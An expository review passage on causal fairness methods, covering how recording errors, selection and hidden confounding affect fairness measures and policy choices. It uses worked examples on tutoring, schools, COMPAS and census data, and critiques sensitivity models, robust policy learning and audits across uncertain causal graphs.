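### Wrong outcomes and missing people

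Both methods depend on accurate records of the outcome for the right people. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied how three kinds of data problem affect fairness checks on predictive models:

- **Proxy outcomes:** the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a company uses biased performance reviews to measure how good its employees are.
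- **Selection:** the data leave people out, as when a bank has repayment records only for applicants who received loans.
- **Other decisions:** the organisation influences the outcome in another way, as when a bank sets interest rates that make some loans harder to repay.

They examined datasets that fairness researchers commonly use and judged that 69% had a proxy outcome, 85% had selection and 85% had outcomes influenced by other decisions. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and 61% had all three. The paper reports 14 datasets, but its appendix records judgements for only 12. On those 12, the figures would be 75%, 92% and 92%, with 67% having all three. The problems are common on either count, although the figures depend on the researchers' views on how people would use each dataset.

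Their method calculates bounds on a fairness measure from people's groups, recorded outcomes and predicted outcomes. The analyst draws a causal graph of how the errors arise and chooses a sensitivity parameter, such as the largest share of outcomes that could be wrong. A solver then searches for the lowest and highest values of the measure among causal models consistent with the graph and the data. If the solver stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

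One test used a model trained on the Adult dataset, which contains American census records, to satisfy equalised odds. This criterion requires the model to have the same false-positive and false-negative rates in each group. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and up to 5% of people missing, the upper bound on the difference between groups reached the measure's maximum, so the data could no longer rule out the worst possible violation.

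A small share of errors can matter a lot because they may all fall in one small group. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people in two groups, and a model misses 20% of the recorded successes in each group. The smaller group has 30 recorded successes. If 5% of all outcomes are recorded incorrectly, 50 people have the wrong outcome. In the worst case, all 30 recorded successes in the smaller group were really failures, and 20 people in that group who were recorded as failures and rejected by the model were really successes. The model then missed every true success in the smaller group, so the true gap in false-negative rates is 80 percentage points instead of zero.

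Real errors are unlikely to follow the worst-case pattern, and assumptions about how they arise can narrow the bounds. The COMPAS data, for instance, miss people who reoffend without getting caught. Suppose every recorded reoffence is real and, among reoffenders in the same group, getting caught is unrelated to the model's prediction. The recorded reoffenders are then representative of all reoffenders in that group, so the group's false-negative rate is correct however many reoffenders are never caught. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and advise analysts to calculate the bounds with few assumptions first.

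Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure. It requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in each group, so errors in the recorded outcomes don't affect it, though people missing from the data can. Predictive parity, which compares how often the model's predictions are right in each group, was generally the most fragile. The ranking of the measures varied between datasets.

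The robustness of demographic parity doesn't help a city that wants to reduce a gap in exam-taking. Demographic parity compares decisions, but the gap is a difference in outcomes, so wrong records affect the measured gap directly. If two groups are the same size and 5% of all students' records are wrong, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points when the measured gap is 15.

### Targeting the wrong gap

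Suppose 40% of students in each of two groups take the exams, but the records miss two fifths of the exam-takers in group A. The recorded rate is 24% in group A and 40% in group B, so the optimiser directs grants to group A to close a gap that doesn't exist. Closing the recorded gap would require raising the true rate in group A to 67%, which would create a real gap of 27 points.

A randomised trial that used the same records would not reveal the mistake, because it would correctly show that the grants raise the recorded rate in group A.

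A policy can also target the wrong outcome even if the records are accurate. Suppose a calculus course would raise exam-taking by 6 points and college entry by 1 point at one school, but raise exam-taking by 4 points and college entry by 3 points at another. An optimiser that maximises exam-taking will choose the first school, and a trial that measures only exam-taking will support that choice. The city would have to track college entry to discover that the second school was better.

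Leaving people out of the data can even make a helpful programme look harmful. Suppose 70 of the 100 young people in a disadvantaged group are in school, and 28 of those 70 (40%) take the exams. A programme keeps another 20 in school, and 4 of them take the exams. The number of exam-takers rises from 28 to 32, but the rate among those in school falls to 36%. An optimiser that minimises the gap in this rate between groups would not select the programme.

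### Counterfactuals in a selected sample

Selection also affects counterfactuals about protected attributes. Most causal models in fairness research assume that the unobserved influences are independent and that the protected attribute shares no causes with the other variables. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that these assumptions treat the data as if a randomised trial had assigned the attribute. In a model of law-school applicants, the assumptions imply that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same range of grades as the women who applied. But some of those men might not have applied if they had been women.

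This can be unfair to applicants who have overcome the greatest obstacles. Someone who earned good grades despite a disability that severely limited study time would probably have done exceptionally well without it. But the model predicts that, without the disability, this person would have done only as well as the average applicant who doesn't have it.

Fawkes and colleagues derived a check that can prove some of these models wrong. In the Adult dataset, a woman in the general population is 0.475 times as likely to be included as a man. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets certain conditions, such as positive working hours, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. For the model's counterfactuals to be correct, her probability of being included if she were a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1. A probability cannot exceed one, so no model with these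 assumptions has the right counterfactuals, however well it fits the data.

Passing this check is not good evidence that the counterfactuals are right, because the check can detect a problem only if some people have a high enough probability of being included in the data. A small sample from a large population could pass even if inclusion depended heavily on both sex and grades. Fawkes and colleagues instead ask researchers to justify the assumption from how the data were collected, for instance as a census or a random sample.

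They did not apply the check to race because they do not think even the whole population resembles a randomised trial. Family education, wealth and neighbourhood already differ by race when a child is born.

### Other checks and what they miss

An analyst can also test the independences that a causal graph implies. For example, if the graph for the New York schools implies that racial make-up and the number of counsellors are unrelated, the analyst can check this against the school records. But a graph can pass the test when an equivalent graph is the correct one, or only because there are too few data to detect a dependence. With 345 schools, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a partial correlation of 0.1 more than half the time.

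A placebo outcome is one that the intervention cannot have affected, such as exam-taking in the year before a calculus course began. Any apparent effect on it must come from something else. Suppose we add exam-taking before the course to the earlier equations for wealth, teaching and exam-taking, and set it equal to 5W plus noise. Regressing it on later teaching would give a slope of 2.5 instead of zero, the same amount that wealth added to the misleading 3.5 slope.

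But a placebo outcome can reveal only confounding that also affects the placebo. If an energetic principal arrived in the same year as the course, exam-taking in the previous year would not reflect the principal's influence, but the estimated effect of the course would still be too high.

Comparing the model's predictions with a randomised trial is a stronger check, because the trial measures the effect of an intervention directly. But a model can predict the average effect correctly and be badly wrong about each group. Suppose it predicts that calculus adds 8 points at majority-white schools and 2 points at majority-Black schools, but the true effect is 5 points at both. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the predicted and actual averages are both 5 points. An optimiser that used the model to maximise exam-taking would send the grants to majority-white schools first. Comparing the predicted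 and actual effects within each group would reveal the error if the trial included enough schools.

The trial's results may also not hold for a larger programme. If the trial funded a few schools far apart, it would provide little evidence about what happens when the city funds 100 schools and many of their students can choose between several new courses.

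## How much hidden confounding can a policy withstand?

An analyst who suspects that a causal model leaves out a common cause usually can't estimate that cause's strength, because models with weak and strong hidden causes can fit the same data equally well. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead assumes a limit on the hidden cause's strength, works out the worst result possible within that limit, and raises the limit until the conclusion changes. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this reasoning back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

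In the earlier schools example, a unit of teaching adds 3.5 − b/2 units of exam-taking, where b is the effect of unrecorded wealth. Suppose the city could spend the same money on a counselling programme that a trial has shown to add 2 units. Teaching is the better choice only if b is below 3, although it helps whenever b is below 7. The true value of b was 5, so teaching helps, but the city should have chosen counselling.

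### The marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly hidden factors can influence who gets an intervention. Let e(x) be the chance that a unit with records x gets it, and e(x, u) the chance for a unit that also has hidden factors u. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

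Hidden factors can therefore multiply or divide the odds of getting the intervention by at most Λ. Setting Λ to 1 means there is no hidden confounding. The model does not limit how strongly the hidden factors affect the outcome. It also assumes that x and u together include every common cause of the intervention and the outcome.

Suppose half of a group of students with identical records attended a tutoring programme. Of the tutored students, 60% took the exams, compared with 50% of the others, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The lowest possible effect depends on two rates that nobody observed: the share of untutored students who would have taken the exams with tutoring, and the share of tutored students who would have taken them without it.

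The model assumes that any type of student is at most Λ times as common in one half as in the other. With Λ = 1.25, because 40% of the tutored students skipped the exams, at most 50% of the untutored students would have skipped them with tutoring, so at least 50% would have taken them. By the same reasoning, at most 60% of the tutored students would have taken the exams without tutoring. In this worst case, 55% of all students would take the exams with or without tutoring, so tutoring has no effect.

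| Λ | A student's true chance of tutoring | Bounds on the effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 1.1 | 48% to 52% | 5.7 to 14.1 |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 0 to 19 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −8.3 to 25 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −17.5 to 32.5 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −45 to 55 |

A larger sample would not narrow these bounds. They are also sharp, meaning no narrower bounds are valid under the same assumptions. According to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), earlier methods based on linear programming produced bounds that were too wide. Those methods reweight the tutored students to represent everyone, but allow weights that don't add up to the right total and then rescale them. In this example, they would give bounds of −23.8 to 41.7 points at Λ = 2, and the bounds would first include zero at Λ = 1.22 instead of 1.25.

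The model also restricts the unseen outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the model essentially treats them as a reweighted version of the outcomes in the data. For example, if no tutored student scored below 400 on the exam, the model assumes, for any value of Λ, that no untutored student would have scored below 400 with tutoring. This could be wrong if the programme turned away everyone with serious difficulties.

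### Different hidden selection in different groups

Hidden selection can change which group should get priority if it is stronger in one group than the other. Suppose group A has the exam-taking rates above, while in group B 65% of tutored students and 50% of untutored students took the exams. The estimated effects are 10 points in group A and 15 in group B, so a city with few tutoring places would give them to group B. Group B's worst case is also better if Λ is the same for both groups. At Λ = 1.25, for instance, its lower bound is 5.6 points and group A's is zero.

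But suppose staff filled group A's places almost at random, while in group B the most determined parents got their children in. With Λ = 1.1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, the effect is between 5.7 and 14.1 points in group A and between −2.1 and 29.2 in group B. Either group could benefit more, and a city that ranks groups by their worst case would now choose group A. A Λ of 1.25 in group B would be enough to reverse the ranking.

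Such a ranking can be unfair if one group has poorer records. When the city has recorded less about how a group's students got their places, Λ has to be larger for that group, which lowers its worst case.

### When a fair predictor stops being fair

Hidden confounding can also undermine a fairness guarantee. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its prediction for each person would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. Kilbertus and colleagues studied a predictor of first-year grades at American law schools. In their assumed graph, race affects both undergraduate grades and admission-test scores, and undergraduate grades affect test scores. They measured the predictor's sensitivity in five steps:

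1. Fit the equations for grades and test scores, assuming that the unobserved influences on the two are independent.
2. Train the predictor only on the residuals, the parts of grades and scores that the equations leave unexplained. Race does not affect these residuals if the model is right, so the predictor is fair under the model.
3. Fit a second model with the same equations, but with a fixed correlation p between the unobserved influences.
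4. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and score would have been if the student's race had been different.
5. Apply the original predictor to these counterfactual students. The average squared change in its predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.

With two features, the worst case within a limit on p is at the limit, so the researchers tried one correlation after another. With more features, they searched for the worst combination, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if three features have hidden influences and one pair is uncorrelated, the other two correlations can't both exceed 0.71. The search adjusts all the correlations gradually and may stop at a combination that isn't the worst, so it can understate the unfairness.

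In the law-school data, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations led to less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small misspecification caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of British health-service staff, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

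Correlated influences don't always make this kind of predictor unfair. Suppose belonging to one group adds 2 points to grades, and test scores equal grades, plus 1 point for that group, plus unobserved influences. A hidden factor such as ambition raises both grades and scores, so a regression overestimates the effect of a grade point on the score as 1.5 instead of 1, and therefore underestimates the direct effect of group membership as 0 instead of 1. If a student in that group had belonged to the other, their grades would be 2 points lower and their score 3 points lower. The regression also predicts a 3-point fall in the score (1.5 × 2), so the residual doesn't change, and neither does the prediction based on it.

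The same cancellation happens with curved relationships if each regression includes every term from the earlier ones and the analyst fits it without a penalty on large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues used such a penalty, so some of the unfairness they measured may come from the penalty rather than confounding. The penalty could also help explain why the unfairness changed so little over most of the range.

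They also report that the fair predictor was less unfair at every correlation than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. However, they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change with a person's race. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much confounding would make the fair predictor as unfair as an ordinary one.

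### Confounding of the protected attribute itself

The cancellation in the grades example fails if a hidden factor is associated with group membership. Suppose half of the 2-point gap in grades comes from family wealth, which is associated with group membership but not caused by it. The regression attributes all 2 points to the group, although changing a student's group would change grades by only 1 point. Changing the group therefore shifts the residual by 1 point, and the prediction is no longer fair.

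*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for this kind of confounding. It separates three sources of a gap between groups: the direct effect of the protected attribute, its indirect effect through other variables, and the spurious association due to common causes. It derives sharp bounds on all three using a generalised marginal sensitivity model, and doesn't require the additive equations that Kilbertus and colleagues used.

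They also use the bounds to train a neural network that satisfies a fairness limit in the worst case. Training minimises prediction error while keeping the upper and lower bounds on each of the three effects within a set distance of zero. The modeller controls the prediction, so only the response of the intermediate variables is uncertain during training. A city that wants to change exam-taking faces more uncertainty, because hidden factors also affect the outcome.

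In simulated data with hidden confounding between the protected attribute and the outcome, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 and 0.14 for a network trained without any fairness limit, 0.05 and 0.06 for a network trained to be fair assuming no hidden confounding, and 0.00 and 0.01 for the robust network. Robust training improved on the network that ignored confounding by about 0.05 on average. The evidence for this improvement is modest because each network was trained only five times and the improvement is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of the network that ignored confounding, which was also 0.05.

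Schröder and colleagues also used a survey of American prisoners to predict the prison sentences of drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust network predicted similar lengths for both. Nobody knows the true causal effects in these data, so the result doesn't show whether the limit removed the right amount of the gap.

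### Choosing a policy for the worst case

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use the marginal sensitivity model to choose a policy. To evaluate a policy from past data, an analyst can weight each person by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they got. Hidden factors make these chances uncertain, so the model allows each weight a range of values. For each candidate policy, Kallus and Zhou find the weights that make it look worst compared with a baseline such as current practice. They then choose the policy with the best worst case.

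If Λ is large enough, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) notes that the theory behind this guarantee covers a class of policies at once, whereas earlier work evaluated one policy at a time. The broader guarantee is necessary because an optimiser tends to select policies whose estimates are too high.

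Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, an American project that ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time. They could therefore learn policies from the confounded observational data and test them on data from the trial. With realistic amounts of confounding, their method could improve on the baseline, while policies learned by ignoring the confounding caused harm.

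#### Worst-case outcome or worst-case gain

How much confounding a policy can withstand also depends on what the optimiser maximises. In the tutoring example with Λ = 2, the share of students taking the exams could be as low as 45% if everyone got tutoring and as low as 37.5% if nobody did. Maximising the worst-case outcome therefore means tutoring everyone, whatever the value of Λ. Maximising the worst-case gain over no tutoring means tutoring nobody once Λ exceeds 1.25, because the programme might then do harm.

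In this example, maximising the worst-case outcome and maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline lead to opposite choices, although Hess and colleagues describe the two objectives as equivalent. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also show that the two objectives can favour different policies.

Jin and colleagues add the option of letting people continue to choose for themselves, and the result of this option is known without any assumption about hidden factors. In the tutoring example it is 55%, which is better than the worst case for either tutoring everyone or tutoring nobody when Λ is 2. With this option, an optimiser that maximises the worst-case outcome also stops recommending tutoring for everyone at Λ = 1.25.

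Maximising the worst-case outcome can also preserve unequal access. Suppose tutoring reaches 80% of one group and 20% of another, and in both groups 60% of tutored and 50% of untutored students take the exams. With Λ = 2 and no option to keep the current arrangement, the worst-case share of the first group taking the exams is 54% if everyone is tutored and 30% if nobody is. For the second group, the shares are 36% and 45%. Maximising the worst case would therefore mean tutoring everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, because the data include more of each group's outcomes under the treatment already common there.

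#### Sharper bounds and better estimates

Kallus and Zhou search for the worst weights by sorting people and finding a single cut-off, with the highest possible weights on one side and the lowest on the other. Hess et al. point out that a small error in the estimated chances can move this cut-off and change many people's weights. Hess et al. and Jin et al. both replace the search with a formula for the sharp bounds, and use corrections that make the estimated bounds much less sensitive to such errors.

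The guarantees in both papers depend on Λ being large enough. Hess and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy in the class does worse than its estimated worst case by more than a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. The policy with the best worst case may not be the best under the actual confounding, so their conclusion that the method finds the optimal policy does not follow. Jin and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible worst case at the same rate that Athey and Wager obtained without hidden confounding. Their framework can include budgets and fairness rules, but it assumes no interference, so it would need changes before a city could use it to choose schools.

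Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, setting Λ to its true value for both robust methods. The table shows the average improvement over random assignment.

| True Λ | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

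The standard method outperformed the researchers' robust method when confounding was weak, but it became much less effective as confounding increased. In practice nobody knows the true Λ, so the researchers also fixed it at 7 and ran their method with assumed values from 1 to 100. Even with an assumed value of 100, their method did significantly better than the standard one.

They also used data from a real trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke patients. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method found the best policy of those they compared, and the method did best with Λ set to 24. But if the four treatments were equally common and half the patients had above-average blood pressure, these deletions would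 change the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about 2. So the value of Λ that works best doesn't necessarily measure how much confounding there is.

In another test, on partly simulated data about home visits to infants, their method improved on random assignment by 2.42 to 3.05, compared with 2.19 for the standard method. The 2.42 was at Λ = 1, which assumes no hidden confounding, so the lead over the standard method at that setting can't come from allowing for hidden confounding. Kallus and Zhou's method achieved almost no improvement, because it tends to return to its baseline when harm remains possible.

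#### Job training and preschool

Jin and colleagues applied both objectives to 9,223 applicants in an American trial of job training. Eligibility was random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, so hidden factors such as motivation could have influenced who took part. If there was no hidden confounding, the best simple rule was to train nearly everyone. Once Λ reached 1.5, the rule with the largest worst-case gain was to train almost no one.

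With Λ = 2, the policy that maximised the worst-case outcome offered training only to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. With Λ = 2.5, only about 4.6% of applicants would have received training. So the recommendation changes a great deal over a range of Λ that would be hard to narrow down.

The results were more stable for Head Start, a federal preschool programme for low-income families. The data covered 3,826 children, of whom 755 had attended Head Start, 2,020 another preschool and 1,051 none. Jin and colleagues looked for the decision tree that would lead to the best vocabulary scores for the children. When they assumed no hidden confounding, the tree assigned nobody to Head Start. With Λ = 3.6, it assigned a disadvantaged group to Head Start and the majority to no preschool. The disadvantaged group's assignment was the same for every value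 of Λ they tried from 1.5 to 4.

With this stability, an agency wouldn't need to know Λ precisely, as long as it was confident that Λ was in this range. The stability doesn't show that Head Start is the best choice for these children, and the researchers had no trial to test the recommendation. They maximised the worst-case outcome, which favours treatments that are already common in a group, and Head Start is a programme for low-income families. The recommendation may therefore partly reflect past enrolment rather than benefit.

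### Choosing Λ

Jin and colleagues chose 3.6 by using the measured factors as a benchmark for the hidden ones. They estimated each child's odds of attending each type of preschool from all the recorded variables, then left out one variable at a time and estimated the odds again. For each variable, they calculated the factor by which the odds changed and took its 95th percentile across children. Family income had the largest value, 3.6, followed by the mother's score on an aptitude test, 2.55. The child's sex had the smallest, about 1.5. Setting Λ to 3.6 roughly assumes that the hidden factors together influence enrolment no more than family income does.

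This comparison gives Λ a concrete meaning, but it can be misleading. Leaving out a variable has little effect if the remaining ones carry much of the same information. The mother's schooling, for instance, had a value of only 1.66, perhaps because her test score and the family's income were still in the model. Several hidden factors could also together have more influence than any one measured variable. And the marginal sensitivity model requires the limit to hold for everyone, whereas 5% of children exceed a 95th percentile.

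The comparison can also make Λ too large, because it is based only on enrolment and not on the outcome. Living next door to a Head Start centre might greatly increase a child's chance of attending without affecting vocabulary. Distance would then have a high value even though omitting it would cause no confounding.

In the job-training study, Jin and colleagues also used random eligibility to set Λ. Eligibility is an instrument, so it bounds the effect of training without any assumption about Λ. They looked for the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity model's lower bounds were no higher than the instrument's for at least 80% of people. This gave 2.5 for the worst-case gain and 4.5 for the worst-case outcome. Λ should describe how people came to take part in training, which doesn't depend on what the optimiser maximises, so the two values can't both measure the strength of the hidden factors.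 At either value, the corresponding rule would have trained very few people.

An analyst can also avoid choosing Λ in advance. Hess and colleagues describe a common strategy, which is to find the smallest value at which the bounds include zero and then consider whether that much confounding is plausible. In the tutoring example this value is 1.25, which means hidden factors would only have to move a student's chance of tutoring from 50% to 56%. Few people who know schools would rule that out. If the value were 10, the chance would have to move to 91%, which is much harder to believe. Experts may disagree about values in between. Jin and colleagues describe the choice of Λ as unresolved and recommend reporting results for a range of values, though they say that choosing one may still require knowledge of the particular case. No value of Λ accounts for wrongly recorded outcomes or people missing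 from the data.

When fairness is the aim, the analyst should make these comparisons separately for each group. If family income strongly influences who gets tutoring in one group but hardly matters in another, a single value for the whole city could be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

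## What can be done when several causal graphs remain plausible?

An analyst who can't tell which causal graph is right can look for a decision that is acceptable under all the plausible ones. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to predictors. They listed a few causal models that experts might defend and trained a predictor to be approximately counterfactually fair under each.

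### Fairness under every model on a short list

Requiring a predictor to be exactly fair under several causal models usually leaves it with no useful information. Suppose a law school predicts first-year results from a weighted sum of each applicant's undergraduate grades and test score. In one causal model, changing an applicant's race would lower the grades by 2 points and the score by 3. A predictor that gives grades a weight of 3 and the score a weight of −2 is exactly fair under this model, because the two changes cancel and the prediction stays the same. In another model, the grades would still fall by 2 points but the score by only 1, so the prediction would fall by 4. Only weights of zero are exactly fair under both models, and they give every applicant the same prediction.

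Russell and colleagues therefore allow the prediction to change by up to ε. Some causal models give a range of possible counterfactuals for each person, and the change then has to stay within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. During training, the predictor incurs this penalty for each person under each model:

λ × max(0, |change in prediction| − ε)

The researchers tried a range of values for λ and kept the smallest one for which the limit held for 95% of people under both models.

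The experiments used two hand-made causal models for each of two datasets. For law-school students, one model treats the unexplained parts of grades and test scores as separate influences, and the other attributes them partly to a hidden factor, the student's knowledge. For the COMPAS court records, the models differ in whether they include certain arrows. The COMPAS predictors were clearly more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, even with a small δ, and they approached the accuracy of an unrestricted predictor as ε grew.

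An alternative is to give each model a probability, find a predictor that is fair under each model, and average those predictors. Russell and colleagues reject this because the averaged prediction for a particular person could be clearly unfair under one model, or even under all of them. A regulator might also want a limit on the worst case.

A city could also require its list of grants to meet the privilege limit under every model. Each additional model would add 22,080 predictions and 1,035 conditions to Kusner and colleagues' program for the New York schools. But there might be no list that meets the limit under every model. In the earlier house-price example, a limit of 8 points was easy to meet if prices affect a school's racial make-up, but generally impossible if race affects prices.

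An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where an analyst would get that list.

### Finding candidate graphs in data

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, far too many to consider by hand. Causal discovery algorithms search for the ones that match the data. Some test which variables are independent given the values of other variables, while others score each graph by how well it fits, minus a penalty for complexity. The result is often a class of equivalent graphs, drawn as one diagram in which plain lines replace the arrows whose direction the data can't determine.

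Causal discovery algorithms can produce different graphs from the same data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared several of them on heart-failure data with a benchmark graph of 27 connections. PC, a standard algorithm, found 7 of the 27 and added 4 others. The estimated direct effect of the protected attribute was −6.88% under the benchmark graph and +3.17% under the graph from FCI, a related algorithm. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign is weak evidence that the choice of graph matters. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) cites other research in which small changes to the assumed graph led to significant disagreements about fairness.

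Experts can rule out some graphs by forbidding impossible arrows, such as one from schooling to year of birth. Analysts can also resample the data and rerun the algorithm that infers the graph to see how much the result depends on the particular people in the records.

### An audit across hundreds of graphs

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, combine discovery, expert restrictions and resampling to check whether an existing classifier is counterfactually fair:

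1. State which arrows are impossible, for example by saying that the protected attribute comes before everything else.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the training data, with replacement, and repeat this (usually 100 times).
3. Run a discovery algorithm on each new dataset.
4. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class, and pool the lists.
5. Fit linear equations to each graph, using the dataset it came from.
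6. Use each fitted model to work out what every person in a test set would have looked like with a different protected attribute, and give these counterfactual people to the classifier.
7. Report the average and spread of the switch rate across the models.

The switch rate is the share of predictions that would change if the person's protected attribute were different. Among people the classifier rejected, it is the share who would have been accepted.

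They tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a binary protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows the switch rate among people with A = 0 who received an unfavorable prediction from a logistic regression.

| Restriction | Graphs listed | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
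| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

The graph counts suggest an explanation for these results. They fit exactly if 91 of the 100 resampled datasets led to a chain connecting A to X₁ and X₁ to X₂, and the other nine led to graphs that connect all three pairs. A chain has three equivalent graphs and a fully connected graph has six, which gives 91 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 327. Only one of the three chain graphs has an arrow from A to X₁. In the other two, A affects nothing, so changing it can't switch any predictions. Without restrictions, about a third of the listed graphs therefore imply serious discrimination and the others imply almost none, so the average of 20.5% is close to neither result.

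Requiring A to come first removes the graphs in which A is an effect, and the remaining graphs agree that the classifier discriminates. Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁, which the simulation contained, removes the correct graphs instead, and the remaining graphs agree almost perfectly that there is no discrimination. The data can't reveal this error, because the chains with the arrow reversed fit equally well. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the listed graphs agree, and they can agree on the wrong answer if an expert's restriction is mistaken.

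Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers trained on the COMPAS records, which predicted whether a defendant would reoffend without using race directly. Causal discovery gave 1,061 graphs without restrictions and 352 when race, age and sex had to come before the other variables. Under the restricted graphs, 42% of the white defendants whom a random forest predicted would not reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The share was 29% for gradient boosting and 27% for logistic regression. The widest of the three intervals ran only from 24.5% to 29.1%, so the type of classifier mattered more than the graph. But the intervals don't account for possible nonlinear relationships or for hidden factors that may affect both race and the other variables.

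For the Adult census data, the audit found no discrimination by sex when the causal order was unrestricted, though with wide uncertainty. When sex, race, age and native country had to come first in the causal order, it found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. This result is less convincing than the one for COMPAS. The researchers used only ten resampled datasets, and they report 29 equivalence classes but 16 graphs for the restricted audit. Those counts can't be right, because ten datasets produce at most ten classes, and 29 classes would contain at least 29 graphs. Fawkes and colleagues' check also showed that the Adult counterfactuals are wrong under any model that treats sex as if a randomised trial had assigned it. All the restricted graphs treat sex this way, so choosing among them can't solve the problem.

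Valério and colleagues vary the graph in their audit and assume no hidden confounding. Their work complements the audit by Kilbertus and colleagues, who kept the graph fixed and varied the hidden confounding. An analyst who doubts both the graph and the absence of hidden confounding would have to vary the two together, which neither group did.

### Learning a coarser graph

With many variables, discovery algorithms run so many independence tests that some of the results will probably be wrong. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by learning arrows between clusters of variables. For example, grouping thirty variables into ten clusters of three reduces the number of pairs from 435 to 45.

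The analyst chooses the clusters, and an existing algorithm learns which clusters affect which. The method then lists the sets of clusters that might confound the relation between the protected attribute and the prediction. If its assumptions hold, at least one of these sets is the right one to adjust for. For each set, the method estimates how much the predictions would differ if everyone belonged to one group rather than another. It then trains a predictor, penalizing the largest of these differences. If the coarse graph doesn't show which clusters to adjust for, the method splits the clusters causing the difficulty and learns the graph again.

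Chikahara compared this cluster method with two methods that learn a graph over individual variables. In simulated linear data with 45 variables in 15 clusters, the average unfairness was 0.020 for the cluster method and 0.040 and 0.052 for the others, with no loss of accuracy. The standard deviation across the 20 datasets was 0.036 for the cluster method, so the advantage was not consistent. On the Adult data, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.014 for the cluster method and 0.015 for both alternatives. These scores depend on a graph taken from earlier research, because nobody knows the true one.

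The cluster method controls differences between groups, so a predictor that passes may still treat a particular person unfairly. The method also discards the arrows inside each cluster, so a city that put calculus courses and counsellors in the same cluster could not learn from the graph which of the two to fund. The clusters also must not create loops. If wealth affects whether a school teaches calculus, and calculus courses raise house prices, wealth and house prices can't form a cluster that leaves out calculus.

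### Weighting graphs by fit

An analyst might want to give more influence to the candidate graphs that fit the data better. *CausalGuard* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when estimating how much a treatment would help each person. The method asks a language model how likely each arrow is, draws candidate graphs using the answers, and deletes arrows that fail an independence test. It weights each graph by its fit to the data and by the language model's answers. It then estimates the effect under each graph, adjusting for the variables that graph calls for, and takes the weighted average of the estimates. Finally, it uses held-out data to set the width of an interval around that average.

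The interval's guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it applies to a noisy version of the weighted average, not to the true effect. As the data grow, the average approaches the true effect only if the weights concentrate on graphs with valid adjustment variables and there is no hidden confounding.

Equivalent graphs fit the data equally well, so fit would not help in the earlier choice between tutoring and counselling. If the graph where tutoring causes grades has weight w, the average effect of tutoring is 0.30w and that of counselling is 0.15, so tutoring looks better when w is above 0.5. But w would depend entirely on the language model's output. Singh and colleagues largely avoid this problem by assuming that the adjustment variables come before the treatment and the outcome after it.

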